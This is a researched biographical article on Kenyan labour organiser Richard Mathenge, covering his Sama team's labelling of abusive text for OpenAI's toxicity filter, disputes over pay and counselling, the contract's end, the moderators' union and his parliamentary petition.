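# Richard Mathenge: from team leader at Sama in Nairobi to labour organiser

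## Who is Richard Mathenge, and how did he come to lead a team at Sama?

Richard Mwaura Mathenge is a Kenyan labour organiser and a former employee of Sama, an outsourcing company that labelled data for technology firms. In 2021 and 2022 he led a team in Nairobi that read and categorised abusive text for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He spoke publicly about the work in 2023 and helped start the African Content Moderators Union. That September, TIME magazine put him on its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI, as Musau reported in *Kenya's Richard Mathenge makes Time Magazine's list of 100 most influential people* (2023).

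Richard Mathenge grew up in Nairobi and earned a degree in public relations at Africa Nazarene University. He worked in customer service before moving into AI. In the biography that accompanies his documentary film *Data Workers Organizing* (2024), he attributes his arrival in "the murky field of tech and AI" to coincidence.

Other accounts of these years do not quite agree. TheWrap, an entertainment business news site, interviewed him and reported that he graduated in 2018 and soon went into Nairobi's technology sector. But the same article says he came to AI after years in customer service, and *Richard Mathenge*, a short profile on the Kenyan news site Kenyans.co.ke, credits him with more than seven years in that field. He started at Sama in 2021, only about three years after a 2018 degree. If the seven-year figure is right, he was working well before he graduated, which is plausible since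 he was 38 in September 2023 and so finished his degree in his early thirties. His own account, in which he came to technology late and by accident, is the better guide.

The Kenyans.co.ke profile is also out of date and still lists him as Sama's team lead. Sundance Collab's *Richard Mathenge*, a more recent biography from the Sundance Institute's online learning site, describes him as a former team lead but does not name Sama. In a study of moderators' working conditions published in May 2026 (Mathenge, Okinyi and Oyange, 2026), he gave his affiliations as the union and Techworker Community Africa, a Nairobi organisation for technology workers that he founded with four others.

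Mathenge applied to Sama in 2021. When TheWrap asked whether he had weighed the drawbacks of the work beforehand, he answered that it was "the COVID season" and that "getting work in a developing country, it's a blessing in itself". He was applying for labelling work in general, and the first project Sama gave him contained nothing disturbing.

### Labelling and moderation

That first project was for self-driving cars. Many of these cars carry lidar, a sensor that fires laser pulses and times their reflections to measure the distance to each point they hit. Together, the points form a three-dimensional picture of the road. The picture has no labels, so a computer can't at first identify one cluster of points as a pedestrian and another as a parked van.

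Mathenge went through the images and labelled people, other vehicles and objects. In this work, called data labelling or data annotation, a person marks examples with categories, and engineers train a model on those examples until it can label new images in a similar way. If a labeller overlooks a pedestrian, that example trains the model to overlook pedestrians too.

Labelling text follows the same procedure, except that the worker reads a passage instead of studying a road, then chooses a category for it from a list. Sama could therefore move a worker from lidar images to written descriptions of violence without changing the basic task, though the experience of doing it would be different.

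Content moderation is a different job from labelling. A moderator decides whether something a user has posted on a platform such as Facebook breaks the rules and has to come down, and the decision takes effect on that post. A labeller produces training examples. The text they label may never appear on any platform, and the label has an effect only later, through the model that engineers train on it.

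Meta, then called Facebook, hired Sama in 2017 to label data, according to a news report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished, and within two years Sama's Nairobi office was also moderating some of the most graphic material on Meta's platforms, including beheadings and child abuse. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop content moderation and all its language work, and return to labelling images and video.

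This shared history helps explain why reporters so often call Mathenge a content moderator, although he was a data labeller and team leader. Musau counted him among the "content moderators" who trained ChatGPT, and Futurism's *About Time* called him a former ChatGPT content moderator. In the same Futurism article, however, Mathenge distinguishes between the two jobs, complaining that the workers behind AI had been "treated as different and less than moderators". He thought that labellers' work was as important and as dangerous as moderators' work, and that labellers deserved the same regard.

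### Sama and its "ethical AI"

Leila Janah founded the company in 2008 as a non-profit called Samasource, from a Sanskrit word for "equal". Its model, known as impact sourcing, was to win outsourcing contracts, mostly from clients in rich countries, and hire poor people to do the work, offering them wages as an alternative to aid. The company later became a for-profit business and raised $14.8 million and then $70 million from investors. Janah died in 2020, the year before Mathenge applied.

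Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) wrote the most detailed outside study of Sama, *The poverty of ethical AI*. They visited two of its centres in Nairobi and one in Gulu, in northern Uganda, in April and May 2023 as part of Fairwork, a research project that scores employers. They put Sama's East African workforce at between 2,000 and 4,000 at any given time. Most of its work was in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images and video, and the lidar project was typical. Sama named Google, Microsoft, Walmart, Ford and eBay among its clients and claimed to have worked with a quarter of the 500 largest American companies.

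Sources differ on where Sama was based, though they usually place its head office in San Francisco. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, describes it as a San Francisco firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, while Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026) calls it Kenyan-headquartered. Most of its East African staff worked in Nairobi.

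Sama advertised itself as an "ethical AI" company, and the claim had some basis. Muldoon and colleagues cite a three-year randomised trial by Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers, which found that people who received training and a job with Sama earned 40% more on average than people who did not. One senior manager estimated that Sama paid 10 to 15% above the going rate in its sector, and workers who had been at rival firms tended to rank it among the better employers.

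However, some of Sama's workers had base pay below a living wage, meaning pay that covers a decent standard of living for a worker and a family. Sama's own staff calculated this at 27,469 Kenyan shillings a month for 2022, about $201. Muldoon and colleagues saw a Kenyan worker's payslip with a base salary of 23,805 shillings, and another worker told them that newcomers started on 20,000. A manager replied that everyone reached the benchmark once Sama counted bonuses and benefits. That is a weaker promise than the one in the company's marketing, which presented the living wage as a minimum. Sama had invited the researchers in and arranged most of the 46 interviews itself, so a hostile sample is unlikely to explain the critical answers. Later in 2023, after seeing the findings, the company raised base pay to the living wage. In April 2026 it told Citizen Digital, in *Samasource to fire 1,108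 employees*, that its teams "receive living wages and full benefits".

Sama also presented itself as a first step into formal employment. Vota (2026) recalls in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* that Sama said workers' incomes would quadruple after four years and that it wanted them to move on within two. But by 2023 managers were telling Muldoon and colleagues that employees often stayed longer than five years. The company had not surveyed its former staff for some time, so it knew little about what happened to those who left.

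Mathenge did not clearly fit the profile that impact sourcing is meant for. According to Sama's own figures for early 2023, 70% of the people it hired in Nairobi under the scheme had lived on less than $1.90 a day, and 76% had been unemployed or underemployed. As a graduate with years of customer service experience, Mathenge does not closely match the first group, although the pandemic may well have put him in the second. His education was not unusual at Sama, however. Of the 46 people interviewed, including managers, 30 had a bachelor's or master's degree, and some managers admitted to preferring graduates because they learned the work faster.

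### Agents, analysts and team leaders

A Sama project had three main roles. Agents, whom the company also called associates, did the labelling and made up most of each team. Quality analysts, who were more senior, checked the labels. A team leader ran the team. Senior delivery managers ranked above the team leaders, dealt with the clients and could oversee hundreds of workers.

A team leader thus had authority over the agents but little say over the terms of the project. Sama's software recorded whether each worker was active, idle or in the bathroom, and the company set strict targets. In 2023 workers told Muldoon and colleagues that team leaders sometimes expected people who had missed a day's target to stay an extra hour without pay. They were describing the company in general, a year after the OpenAI project ended, not Mathenge's team. Still, their account gives an idea of his position.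 He worked closely enough with the agents to see how they were coping, and he was answerable for their output.

He began as an agent. His own biography lists both jobs, "data annotator and team lead", without dates, but TheWrap reports that he labelled lidar images himself and then led a team working on OpenAI's text. That text work was over by the end of March 2022, so Sama must have promoted him within about fifteen months of hiring him, and perhaps much sooner. The company made a point of promoting from within. His public relations degree and years of dealing with customers would have made him an obvious candidate, though this is an inference.

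### What the client buys

A technology company that needs labelled data could hire its own labellers or post small tasks on an online platform, where strangers complete them for a few cents each. Muldoon and colleagues found that more of the complex work was going to outsourcing companies like Sama, which could guarantee greater accuracy. A Sama spokesperson told Perrigo that the hourly rate in OpenAI's contract with Sama covered infrastructure as well as the salaries and benefits of the agents, quality analysts and team leaders, so no worker received the full rate as a wage.

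Clients also paid for the freedom to expand and shrink a project at short notice. Senior managers told Muldoon and colleagues that at any time Sama might have 40,000 applications on file, 2,000 people who had finished its introductory course, and 1,000 former project workers "on the bench". Those on the bench waited, unpaid, for the next project. Most workers in the study had contracts of one or three months, and a few had one-week contracts, although management described yearly contracts as the norm. Sama moved to twelve-month contracts later in 2023. When Mathenge's lidar project finished two years earlier, a transfer to another client's work would have been lucky.

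Mathenge's employer was Sama, the contractor, which hired him, paid him and could dismiss him. When Perrigo asked about conditions, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. But the client also has some control, because it sets the task and can end it. One worker told Muldoon and colleagues that managers answered complaints of fatigue with "if the client pulls out you are out of a job".

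In April 2026 Meta ended a contract with Sama, about two months after newspapers reported that Sama's workers had been viewing intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses. Sama sent redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi, according to allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends*. In November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that the company was winding down altogether.

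Workers could find it difficult even to document who had employed them and on what terms. Mathenge and colleagues used European data protection law to obtain the employment contracts and confidentiality agreements of moderators in Kenya and Nigeria whose outsourcing companies had never given them copies. The news site Rest of World reported one such case in an article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A former Facebook moderator asked Sama and Meta for her records. Sama sent her some payslips and part of a confidentiality agreement. She learned from Meta's reply that Sama had been passing her data to Meta, its client. Mathenge also worked with Pidoux, Kypraiou and colleagues on *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), an attempt to trace the companies behind labelling and moderation jobs on the continent.

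### Two years at Sama, five months of OpenAI text

Mathenge says he worked at Sama for two years, which would run into 2023 if counted from 2021. The OpenAI text work he became known for took up at most five months, roughly a fifth of that time. Perrigo found that OpenAI began sending passages in November 2021 and that Sama delivered the last labelled batch in March 2022.

Sama ended the project early and moved most of the roughly three dozen workers to other, lower-paid work, and some lost their jobs. If Mathenge did spend two years at Sama, he was among those who stayed.

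## What did his team do for OpenAI, and on what terms?

Mathenge's team labelled text so that OpenAI could build an automatic detector for abusive language. OpenAI needed one because GPT-3, its language model before ChatGPT, was prone to producing violent, sexist and racist remarks. The company had trained GPT-3 on hundreds of billions of words from the internet, and as Perrigo pointed out, even hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean that text by hand. Facebook and other social media companies had already got around this problem by training models on labelled examples of hate speech, then using them to find more.

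### From passage to filter

OpenAI researchers reviewed tens of thousands of passages of text and sent them to Sama in batches. Some passages came from the worst parts of the internet and AI systems generated others, according to *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), a Wall Street Journal podcast episode based on Karen Hao's interviews with workers in Nairobi. The podcast took this account of the sources from an OpenAI research paper, which may not describe the same texts that Sama received. The workers didn't know where the passages came from, and at first they didn't know that the client was OpenAI.

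An agent read each passage and chose a category for it. Mathenge told TheWrap that his team's options included child sexual abuse material, erotic sexual content, illegal content and nonsexual content. Some categories had subcategories, such as incest. Sama had separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, and Mathenge's list suggests he led the one for sexual content. Mophat Okinyi, a quality analyst who worked under him, told The Wall Street Journal that he was on that team.

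Quality analysts then checked the agents' choices. Some passages were hard to classify. In early March 2022 a Sama employee asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence if its portrayal of consent became ambiguous partway through. The document that Perrigo saw contains no answer. Such questions affect the finished product because if one agent labels a story like this as violence and another as erotica, the model trains on contradictory examples.

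OpenAI used the labels to train a toxicity classifier. Such a classifier gives a passage a score for each category, perhaps 0.9 for sexual content and 0.1 for violence. During training, software compares the scores with the human labels over thousands of examples and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. Engineers then test the classifier on passages not in the training set. If it does well enough, it can sort text much faster than any team of readers.

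OpenAI could run the classifier on ChatGPT's answers and block abusive ones before users saw them. It could also use it on the training data for later models and remove passages with high scores. A spokesperson confirmed to Perrigo that Sama's workers had contributed to both efforts. Hao said that ChatGPT was more likely to produce harmful content in Swahili, the native language of one worker she interviewed, because OpenAI had done most of its safety work in English.

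Companies have since found ways to use less human labelling. In an August 2023 interview with CJR, *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*, Perrigo mentioned OpenAI's new finding that GPT-4 could moderate content roughly as well as a person. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters trained on examples that language models wrote from a list of rules.

### Why some accounts call it RLHF

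The interview in TheWrap first appeared in the newsletter Big Technology as *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him* (Kantrowitz, 2023), and it introduced many readers to Mathenge. Both the interview and the accompanying Big Technology Podcast episode, *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Was Traumatizing*, present his work as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In RLHF, people judge a chatbot's answers to prompts, often by picking the better of two. Engineers train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the chatbot itself to write answers that the second model scores highly.

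The evidence suggests that Sama's project used a different method. The agents sorted passages by content rather than comparing answers or rating their helpfulness. The contracts that Perrigo reviewed were for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, and OpenAI's statement described the product as a tool to detect toxic content. TIME's later profile *Mophat Okinyi* also describes an algorithm for detecting what ChatGPT shouldn't say. The two methods are easy to confuse because both use human judgements to make a chatbot safer, and some of the passages were themselves AI-generated.

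TheWrap credits Mathenge's team with ChatGPT's refusals to write explicit scenes. A filter can block such a scene, but ChatGPT's written refusals may result more from RLHF, which other people carried out.

### The contracts and the headcount

OpenAI signed three one-year contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, and agreed to pay $12.50 an hour. Because Sama cancelled early, it never received the full amount. OpenAI put the value of the partnership at about $150,000.

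Perrigo counted around three dozen workers across the three teams. Rowe (2023), in *It’s destroyed me completely*, a Guardian article, gives 51, and The Wall Street Journal gives about 50. The counts may cover different groups of people. Rowe, drawing on former workers who petitioned Kenya's parliament, describes the 51 as reviewing "texts, and some images", so that figure could include people from a short image project that OpenAI also gave Sama. Perrigo was describing only the text teams. People may also have joined or left during the five months.

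The $150,000 doesn't quite match either headcount. At $12.50 an hour, it pays for 12,000 hours of work, which three dozen people on nine-hour shifts would complete in 37 working days. The project lasted about five months, so either Sama didn't bill for everyone's time or the teams were below full strength for much of it.

### Workload and pay

Mathenge's team worked nine hours a day, five days a week. The workers and Sama disagree about how much they had to read in that time and how much they earned.

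| Disputed figure | Amount | Who gave it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250, or 2.2 to 3.6 minutes each | Three workers | Perrigo |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 70, or 7.7 minutes each | Sama | Perrigo |
| Passages per day | Up to 700, or about 46 seconds each over nine hours | Okinyi | Rowe |
| Hourly take-home pay | $1.32 to $2 | TIME's investigation | Perrigo |
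| Hourly take-home pay | $1.46 to $3.74 | Sama | Perrigo |
| Hourly pay | About $1, sometimes less | Mathenge | TheWrap |

The length of the passages explains some of the variation in workload. The Wall Street Journal reported that they began at no more than two sentences and grew to five or six paragraphs. Perrigo's sources described a range from about 100 words to well over 1,000. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, a 1,000-word passage takes four minutes, so 150 of them would not fit in a shift. Someone could read 700 short passages in a day, particularly a quality analyst like Okinyi, who was checking other people's labels.

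The billing gives another rough check. If OpenAI paid for 12,000 hours, that is about 1,330 shifts. At Sama's figure of 70 passages a shift, the agents would have labelled about 93,000 passages, and at the workers' figure of 150 to 250, between 200,000 and 330,000. Perrigo reported that OpenAI sent tens of thousands, which is closer to the total from Sama's figure. But in labelling projects, several people often label the same passage to catch errors, and if Sama's agents did this, the workers' figures could be right too. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets, so any quota would have come from Sama.

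Perrigo had better evidence on pay because he had seen payslips. Three employees told him that an agent's basic salary was 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month, about $170. Agents also received a monthly bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit, and could earn commission for accuracy and speed. In total, an agent took home at least $1.32 an hour after tax, or $1.44 if they exceeded every target. A quality analyst who met all the targets could take home $2 an hour.

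Mathenge's lower figure is close to the basic salary alone, which works out at 94 cents an hour over 20 nine-hour shifts, so he may have left out the bonus. Sama declined to say which jobs paid close to $3.74, the top of its range. That range may include team leaders, whom Perrigo's figures don't mention.

Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. Agents took home less than that, as did workers at the bottom of the pay range Sama gave, though Sama's figures are after tax. Sama told Quartz, in an article that the AI Incident Database republished, that the comparable American wage was $30 to $45 an hour. That is hard to believe, because the job could pay less than a receptionist's minimum wage.

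Sama also told The Wall Street Journal that it used a recognised formula for a living wage. It said the $12.50 hourly rate was higher than these wages because it also covered overheads and the people who checked and supervised the work. The mismatch between the contract's value and the headcount gives this some support, because it suggests that one billed hour paid for more than one person's hour, but it doesn't show how much Sama kept. OpenAI told TheWrap it had believed it was paying the contractors $12.50 an hour, and told The Wall Street Journal it hadn't known that the workers received only a small fraction of the fee. But OpenAI was buying a service from an outsourcing company, so it should have expected wages to be lower than the fee, and it could have asked how much lower.

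### Counselling

Mathenge remembers working in a secluded part of the office, where other employees couldn't see the screens. His team ended the day with a group call in which they told one another about the worst things they had read. Perrigo, who had previously interviewed moderators who watched videos, told CJR that he had been slow to understand how text could traumatise people. One of his sources explained that the material "seeps into your brain" after weeks and months of reading.

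As team leader, Mathenge saw people becoming withdrawn and reluctant to come to work. "I can tell when my team is not doing well," he told TheWrap. He reported this to Sama's wellness department but found the staff "very non-committal", he told Rowe. A counsellor eventually came, but Mathenge thought him unqualified because he asked basic questions, such as what their names were and how they found the work. Okinyi similarly complained that after eight hours of reading such text, a worker would go to a session and be asked "How was your day?"

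All four employees whom Perrigo interviewed said that the work had left them mentally scarred. They said that counselling sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of the pressure to be more productive. Two had been offered only group sessions, and one said that managers repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. The four spoke anonymously and may include people who later gave interviews under their own names, such as Mathenge and Okinyi, so the accounts may not be independent.

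Sama rejected the claim about group sessions, saying that workers could see licensed therapists individually or in groups at any time. It also told Rowe that their medical benefits covered psychiatrists. Sama may well have had therapists available, but they would have been of little use to an agent who couldn't leave the desk without missing a target, which was the workers' complaint. Sama told The Wall Street Journal that its leadership had been unaware of the project's psychological effects, which would mean that Mathenge's warning never got beyond the wellness department.

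OpenAI said it had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling, limited people's exposure to explicit content and let them opt out of any work without a penalty. An agent who opted out would presumably have lost the $70 bonus, which was nearly a third of the monthly pay before commission. OpenAI also told TheWrap that it had chosen Sama partly for its "commitment to good practices". When OpenAI later asked about working conditions, Sama replied that it was leaving content moderation.

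Mathenge was still proud of what the team had done. "For me, and for us, we are very proud," he told TheWrap.

### How the contract ended

In February 2022 Sama began a pilot project, apparently unrelated to ChatGPT, to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Sama delivered 1,400 images, and OpenAI paid $787.50 for them, about 56 cents each. According to a billing document that Perrigo reviewed, some of the images were in category C4, OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse.

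Sama said its agreement for the pilot hadn't mentioned illegal content and that OpenAI added instructions about "some illegal categories" after the work had started. Sama's East African team objected. The company then stopped the pilot, gave notice on all its other work for OpenAI and dismissed the employees who had accepted the request without proper vetting. OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted C4 material and hadn't opened the images, so it couldn't confirm what they were.

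Four employees said managers gave them another reason for the decision, which was Perrigo's investigation into Sama's moderation work for Facebook, published in TIME on 14 February. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues: "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work." Sama was already losing business over the article. A Lufthansa subsidiary had its name removed from Sama's website and then stopped working with the company.

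The timing fits both explanations, and they are compatible. Illegal images would have been a serious problem for Sama at any time, and more so in the week when a magazine was exposing its other work. A Sama spokesperson later told Rowe that the company had cancelled to focus on computer vision. Sama did leave all language and moderation work in 2023, but that shift doesn't explain why it dropped OpenAI within weeks and kept moderating for Facebook for another year.

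Rowe dates the cancellation to March 2022, probably because Sama delivered its last labels then. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 450*, the workers learned of it in February. Human resources staff told them at a meeting that Sama didn't want to expose them to such content again. One worker told Perrigo, "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families."

Sama said it gave full notice and offered people places on another project. Alex Kairu, one of the petitioners, moved straight to labelling images of cars. But the new work paid no explicit-content bonus, and not everyone kept a job. Mathenge told Rowe that they felt they had been "left without an income, while dealing on the other hand with serious trauma".

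## How did he become a public organiser in 2023?

At the start of 2023, few people outside Sama and OpenAI knew about their contract. Perrigo revealed it in TIME on 18 January, less than two months after ChatGPT's release. The four Sama employees he interviewed spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods. Mathenge does not appear in the article, and nothing in it suggests he was a source.

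By 1 May he was speaking under his own name. Musau says he went public that day, when he and other workers voted to form a union. His reasons for using his name are less clear. If his two years at Sama began in 2021, he had left or was about to leave, and would have had less to fear from the company than the people Perrigo interviewed.

Other Sama workers also organised or went to court. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, had tried to start a workers' union called the Alliance in 2019, and Sama fired him. He later sued both Sama and Facebook in a Nairobi court. In January 2023 Sama gave up its $3.9 million moderation contract with Facebook, which ended about 200 jobs. According to Nation's *Facebook, Youtube and TikTok content moderators in Kenya form labour union*, 184 moderators who lost their jobs that month sued Meta for unfair dismissal.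 Coda Story, an online magazine, put their claim at $1.6 billion.

Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it neither had a base nor traded in Kenya. A court rejected that argument in Motaung's case in February, and in April a Kenyan judge again ruled that Meta could face a lawsuit in the country. By May, Facebook's moderators had lawyers and two favourable rulings, and many former employees were aggrieved. Mathenge joined the campaign the moderators had already begun and brought the ChatGPT workers' case into it.

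### The vote of 1 May

TIME reported that more than 150 current and former workers met at the Mövenpick Hotel in Nairobi on Labour Day. All had worked for outsourcing companies on material for Facebook, TikTok or ChatGPT. Nation counted 200 people from Sama and Majorel, the contractor that employed TikTok's moderators, and added YouTube to the platforms. Together, they had moderated content in 14 African languages. The higher count may include people who came but did not vote, though that is a guess.

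The ChatGPT workers were a minority at the meeting. TIME did not say how many came, but even if all 51 people in the highest estimate of the OpenAI teams had been there, they would have made up only about a third of those present. Most of the others were moderators, and the new union was called the African Content Moderators Union. Mathenge, a data labeller joining a moderators' union, complained at the meeting that AI workers had been treated as "less than moderators". He was arguing that his colleagues belonged in the union.

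He called the vote "an historic step" and added, "The way is long but we are determined to fight on". He said the aim was to stop others from suffering the abuse that he and his colleagues had. The union could do little for him, because his OpenAI project had ended more than a year earlier. Sama had also planned to leave moderation by March, which left many of the people in the hotel without an employer to bargain with. Majorel's staff still had one. James Oyange, a former TikTok moderator who was organising his old colleagues at Majorel, also spoke that day. He later wrote the 2026 study of moderators' working conditions with Mathenge and Okinyi.

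Two non-profits, Foxglove in London and Superrr Lab in Germany, paid for the event. Foxglove, a legal organisation that was supporting the cases against Meta, received some of its money from the Ford Foundation and the Open Society Foundation. Workers on less than $2 an hour were unlikely to hire a conference room themselves. TIME traces the union back to Motaung's attempt in 2019, which came from inside Sama's own workforce, though someone hostile to the union could cite the funding to call it a foreign project.

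The workers voted to register a union, but registration itself was a decision for the state. Workers can found an organisation, choose leaders and recruit members by agreeing among themselves, but registration gives a union legal standing that an employer cannot easily ignore. Mercy Mutemi, the lawyer for Motaung and other claimants against Meta, spoke of registration as still to come, promising support to the moderators "as they register the trade union and bargain for fair conditions".

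News reports often missed this distinction. Nation's headline described the moderators as forming a union, and Sundance Collab gives 1 May 2023 as its founding date. Coda Story wrote more carefully of a "drive to create" one. In September 2024, sixteen months after the vote, TIME's profile *Mophat Okinyi* reported that the union was still going through Kenya's bureaucracy to become officially registered.

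### The petition to parliament

In July Mathenge and three other former Sama workers, Mophat Okinyi, Alex Kairu and Bill Mulinya, petitioned Kenya's National Assembly on behalf of the whole team. Privacy International's *Kenyan content moderators sue over working conditions* dates a TechCrunch report on the petition to 14 July.

Despite that title, the four were petitioning legislators, not suing anyone. A petition asks legislators to look into a problem and change the law, but it gives the petitioners no right to compensation. In a lawsuit, a judge decides whether a company broke the law and may award damages. The two were easy to confuse because several lawsuits against Meta and Sama were under way at the time. Citizen Digital's *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*, which quotes the petition at length, calls it "court documents".

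The petitioners complained that Sama had hired them on temporary contracts that "did not describe sufficiently the nature of the job", so they had not knowingly agreed to read and categorise accounts of rape, child abuse, suicide and murder. They also said that they received no psychosocial support during the project and that the work had left them with severe mental illness, including post-traumatic stress disorder. Finally, they complained that the contract had ended abruptly and that Sama had sent them home while they were ill.

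The petition also alleged that American technology companies used contractors to export "harmful and dangerous work" to young Kenyans, who had less protection than full-time employees and whom the companies "disposed of at will". ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition* quotes its further argument that the government was encouraging young people to take digital jobs while the constitution guaranteed them protection from this kind of exploitation, so the laws on employment and workplace health should match the constitution.

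Some of these allegations are stronger than what the petitioners told journalists. Mathenge himself described a visit from a counsellor, so by his account the workers had some support, though not enough. Rowe reported that Sama immediately offered another job to Kairu, one of the four, so it did not send everyone home. The complaint about the contracts is harder to dismiss, because the workers did not know at first that OpenAI was the client, and it is plausible that they did not know what its texts would contain.

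The petitioners asked the National Assembly to:

- investigate working conditions at Sama and at other companies in Kenya that do moderation and AI work for firms such as Meta, TikTok, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI
- examine whether the Ministry of Labour had protected the young people working for them
- see that companies which contributed to the exploitation of young Kenyans lost their licences
- pass a law to regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work
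- amend the Employment Act to protect outsourced workers
- amend the law on occupational health so that exposure to harmful content counts as a workplace hazard

Nearly all of this concerned Kenyan institutions and companies operating in Kenya, which was sensible because Kenya's parliament could do little to OpenAI directly, while the petitioners' employer was a local company. Nairobi News' *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content* names the employer as Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited. EPZ stands for export processing zone, a status Kenya grants to businesses producing for foreign customers.

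### How OpenAI and Sama answered

In a statement to ITWeb Africa, OpenAI recognised that annotators in Kenya and elsewhere did "challenging work" and called their efforts "immensely valuable". It said the work had to be done "humanely and willingly", so "we establish and share our own ethical and wellness standards". ITWeb Africa noted that the company did not respond to the specific claims about illness and missing support. OpenAI declined to comment when Rowe asked a few weeks later.

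The emphasis had been different in January, when OpenAI told Perrigo that Sama was responsible for mental health care. The July statement is in the present tense, so it is unclear whether OpenAI already had such standards in 2021 or whether Sama had to follow them. If Sama did have to follow them, OpenAI had reason to check what was happening in Nairobi; otherwise, OpenAI can't use the standards to answer the petition.

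Sama did answer specific claims. It told Rowe that the workers had had access to therapists, full notice and the offer of another project.

Kenya's Ministry of Labour, whose record the petitioners wanted parliament to examine, declined to comment. Foxglove also supported the petition, and its director, Cori Crider, told Rowe she did not expect the government to respond soon.

### What his interviews added

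Mathenge gave several interviews that year. They are valuable mainly because he had been a team leader and could see changes in a whole group of people over several months. He described the project from that position in his interview with Kantrowitz for the Big Technology newsletter and podcast.

Mathenge told Rowe that the economic situation let Sama recruit young, educated Kenyans who were desperate for work. "This was our first, ideal job," he said. Mathenge himself had already spent years in customer service, so he was presumably speaking for his team. The remark also bears on OpenAI's condition that people do such work "willingly", because someone with few alternatives can agree to a job and still have little room to refuse a particular assignment once they have started.

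The Wall Street Journal's reporting, including its podcast, also featured Okinyi, who had checked labels on the same team. This helped corroborate Mathenge's account, because two people with different roles were now describing the same project under their own names, and readers no longer had to rely on anonymous witnesses. But their accounts are not fully independent, since they supported the same cause and had petitioned parliament together.

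Mathenge also appeared on a podcast with Justin Hendrix, the editor of the website Tech Policy Press. According to the episode description on Metacast, the other guests were Oyange, the former Facebook moderator Sonia Kgomo, and Njenga Kimani, a researcher at the Nairobi pro-democracy group Siasa Place. By bringing together workers from TikTok, Meta and OpenAI, the episode presented the problem as industry-wide, as the petition had, rather than as one bad contract at Sama.

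### The TIME list

On 7 September 2023 TIME published its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI. In a press release, TIME (2023) called Mathenge a "labor organizer" and grouped him with scientists, researchers and activists concerned with ethics, bias and safety. People of Color in Tech's *TIME100 AI Spotlights Diverse Leaders In AI Influencers List* (2023) gives his title on the list as organiser at the African Content Moderators Union. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) placed him outside both its Leaders section, which consisted of executives and investors, and its Innovators section, which included artists and company founders.

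The profile mentioned the January investigation, the union vote and the petition. Mathenge told the magazine, "It was our obligation to reach out to Parliament," and said that the people behind AI "are being treated as trash".

Musau told Kenyan readers that TIME had commended Mathenge for championing the human labour "that makes large language models safer to use". The same phrase appears in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, the general introduction by TIME's editor-in-chief, Jacobs (2023), who was explaining that there are people behind every advance in AI and did not mention Mathenge. Musau also said that TIME had recognised him for "advancing AI's influence across the world", which fits poorly with his having just asked parliament to investigate AI companies.

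TIME's editors and reporters collected recommendations from dozens of sources, put together hundreds of nominations and cut them down over several months, without trying to measure influence. They knew Mathenge's work much better than most editors would have, because Perrigo had exposed the OpenAI contract in TIME and the magazine had also reported on Motaung and the union vote. That does not make him a bad choice, but it makes his selection weak evidence of how well known he was elsewhere.

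The list also included Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and the heads of two companies that supply labelled data, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Manu Chopra of the Indian start-up Karya. TIME evidently regarded data work as an important part of the industry, and Mathenge spoke for the people who did it. Unlike Altman, he could not change the terms of a labelling contract, but he could draw attention to them and organise the workers. In September 2023 his union was unregistered and his petition was two months old, so the listing recognised his efforts rather than any changes they had achieved.

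TIME had a financial connection to Sama, Mathenge's former employer. Marc Benioff, who owns the magazine with his wife Lynne, is chief executive of the software company Salesforce, which has invested in Sama. Jacobs said in 2023 that the magazine disclosed the Benioffs' and Salesforce's AI investments where relevant. TIME disclosed the Sama connection in *Mophat Okinyi*, its profile of Mathenge's former colleague for the 2024 list. The connection gave TIME a reason to go easy on Sama, so it can hardly explain why the editors honoured one of the company's critics.

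## What does he want changed, and how much has changed?

Mathenge set out his demands most fully in *Data Workers Organizing*, his 2024 film about conditions at Sama and the founding of the union. He made it for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project in which data workers investigate their own workplaces. After he and the project's team discussed how to tell the story, team member Adio Dinika travelled to Nairobi and helped with the interviews. Three other former Sama workers, Mophat Okinyi, Kings and Maureen, appear in the film. Mathenge chose video because people "struggle to believe" that companies advertising themselves as ethical could treat workers so badly.

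In the text that accompanies the film, he asks technology companies to pay living wages, be open about how they set pay, and reward good performance. He wants them to recruit fairly and to offer workers training and chances of promotion. He also calls for industry-wide labour standards, compliance with government regulation, and an important role for unions.

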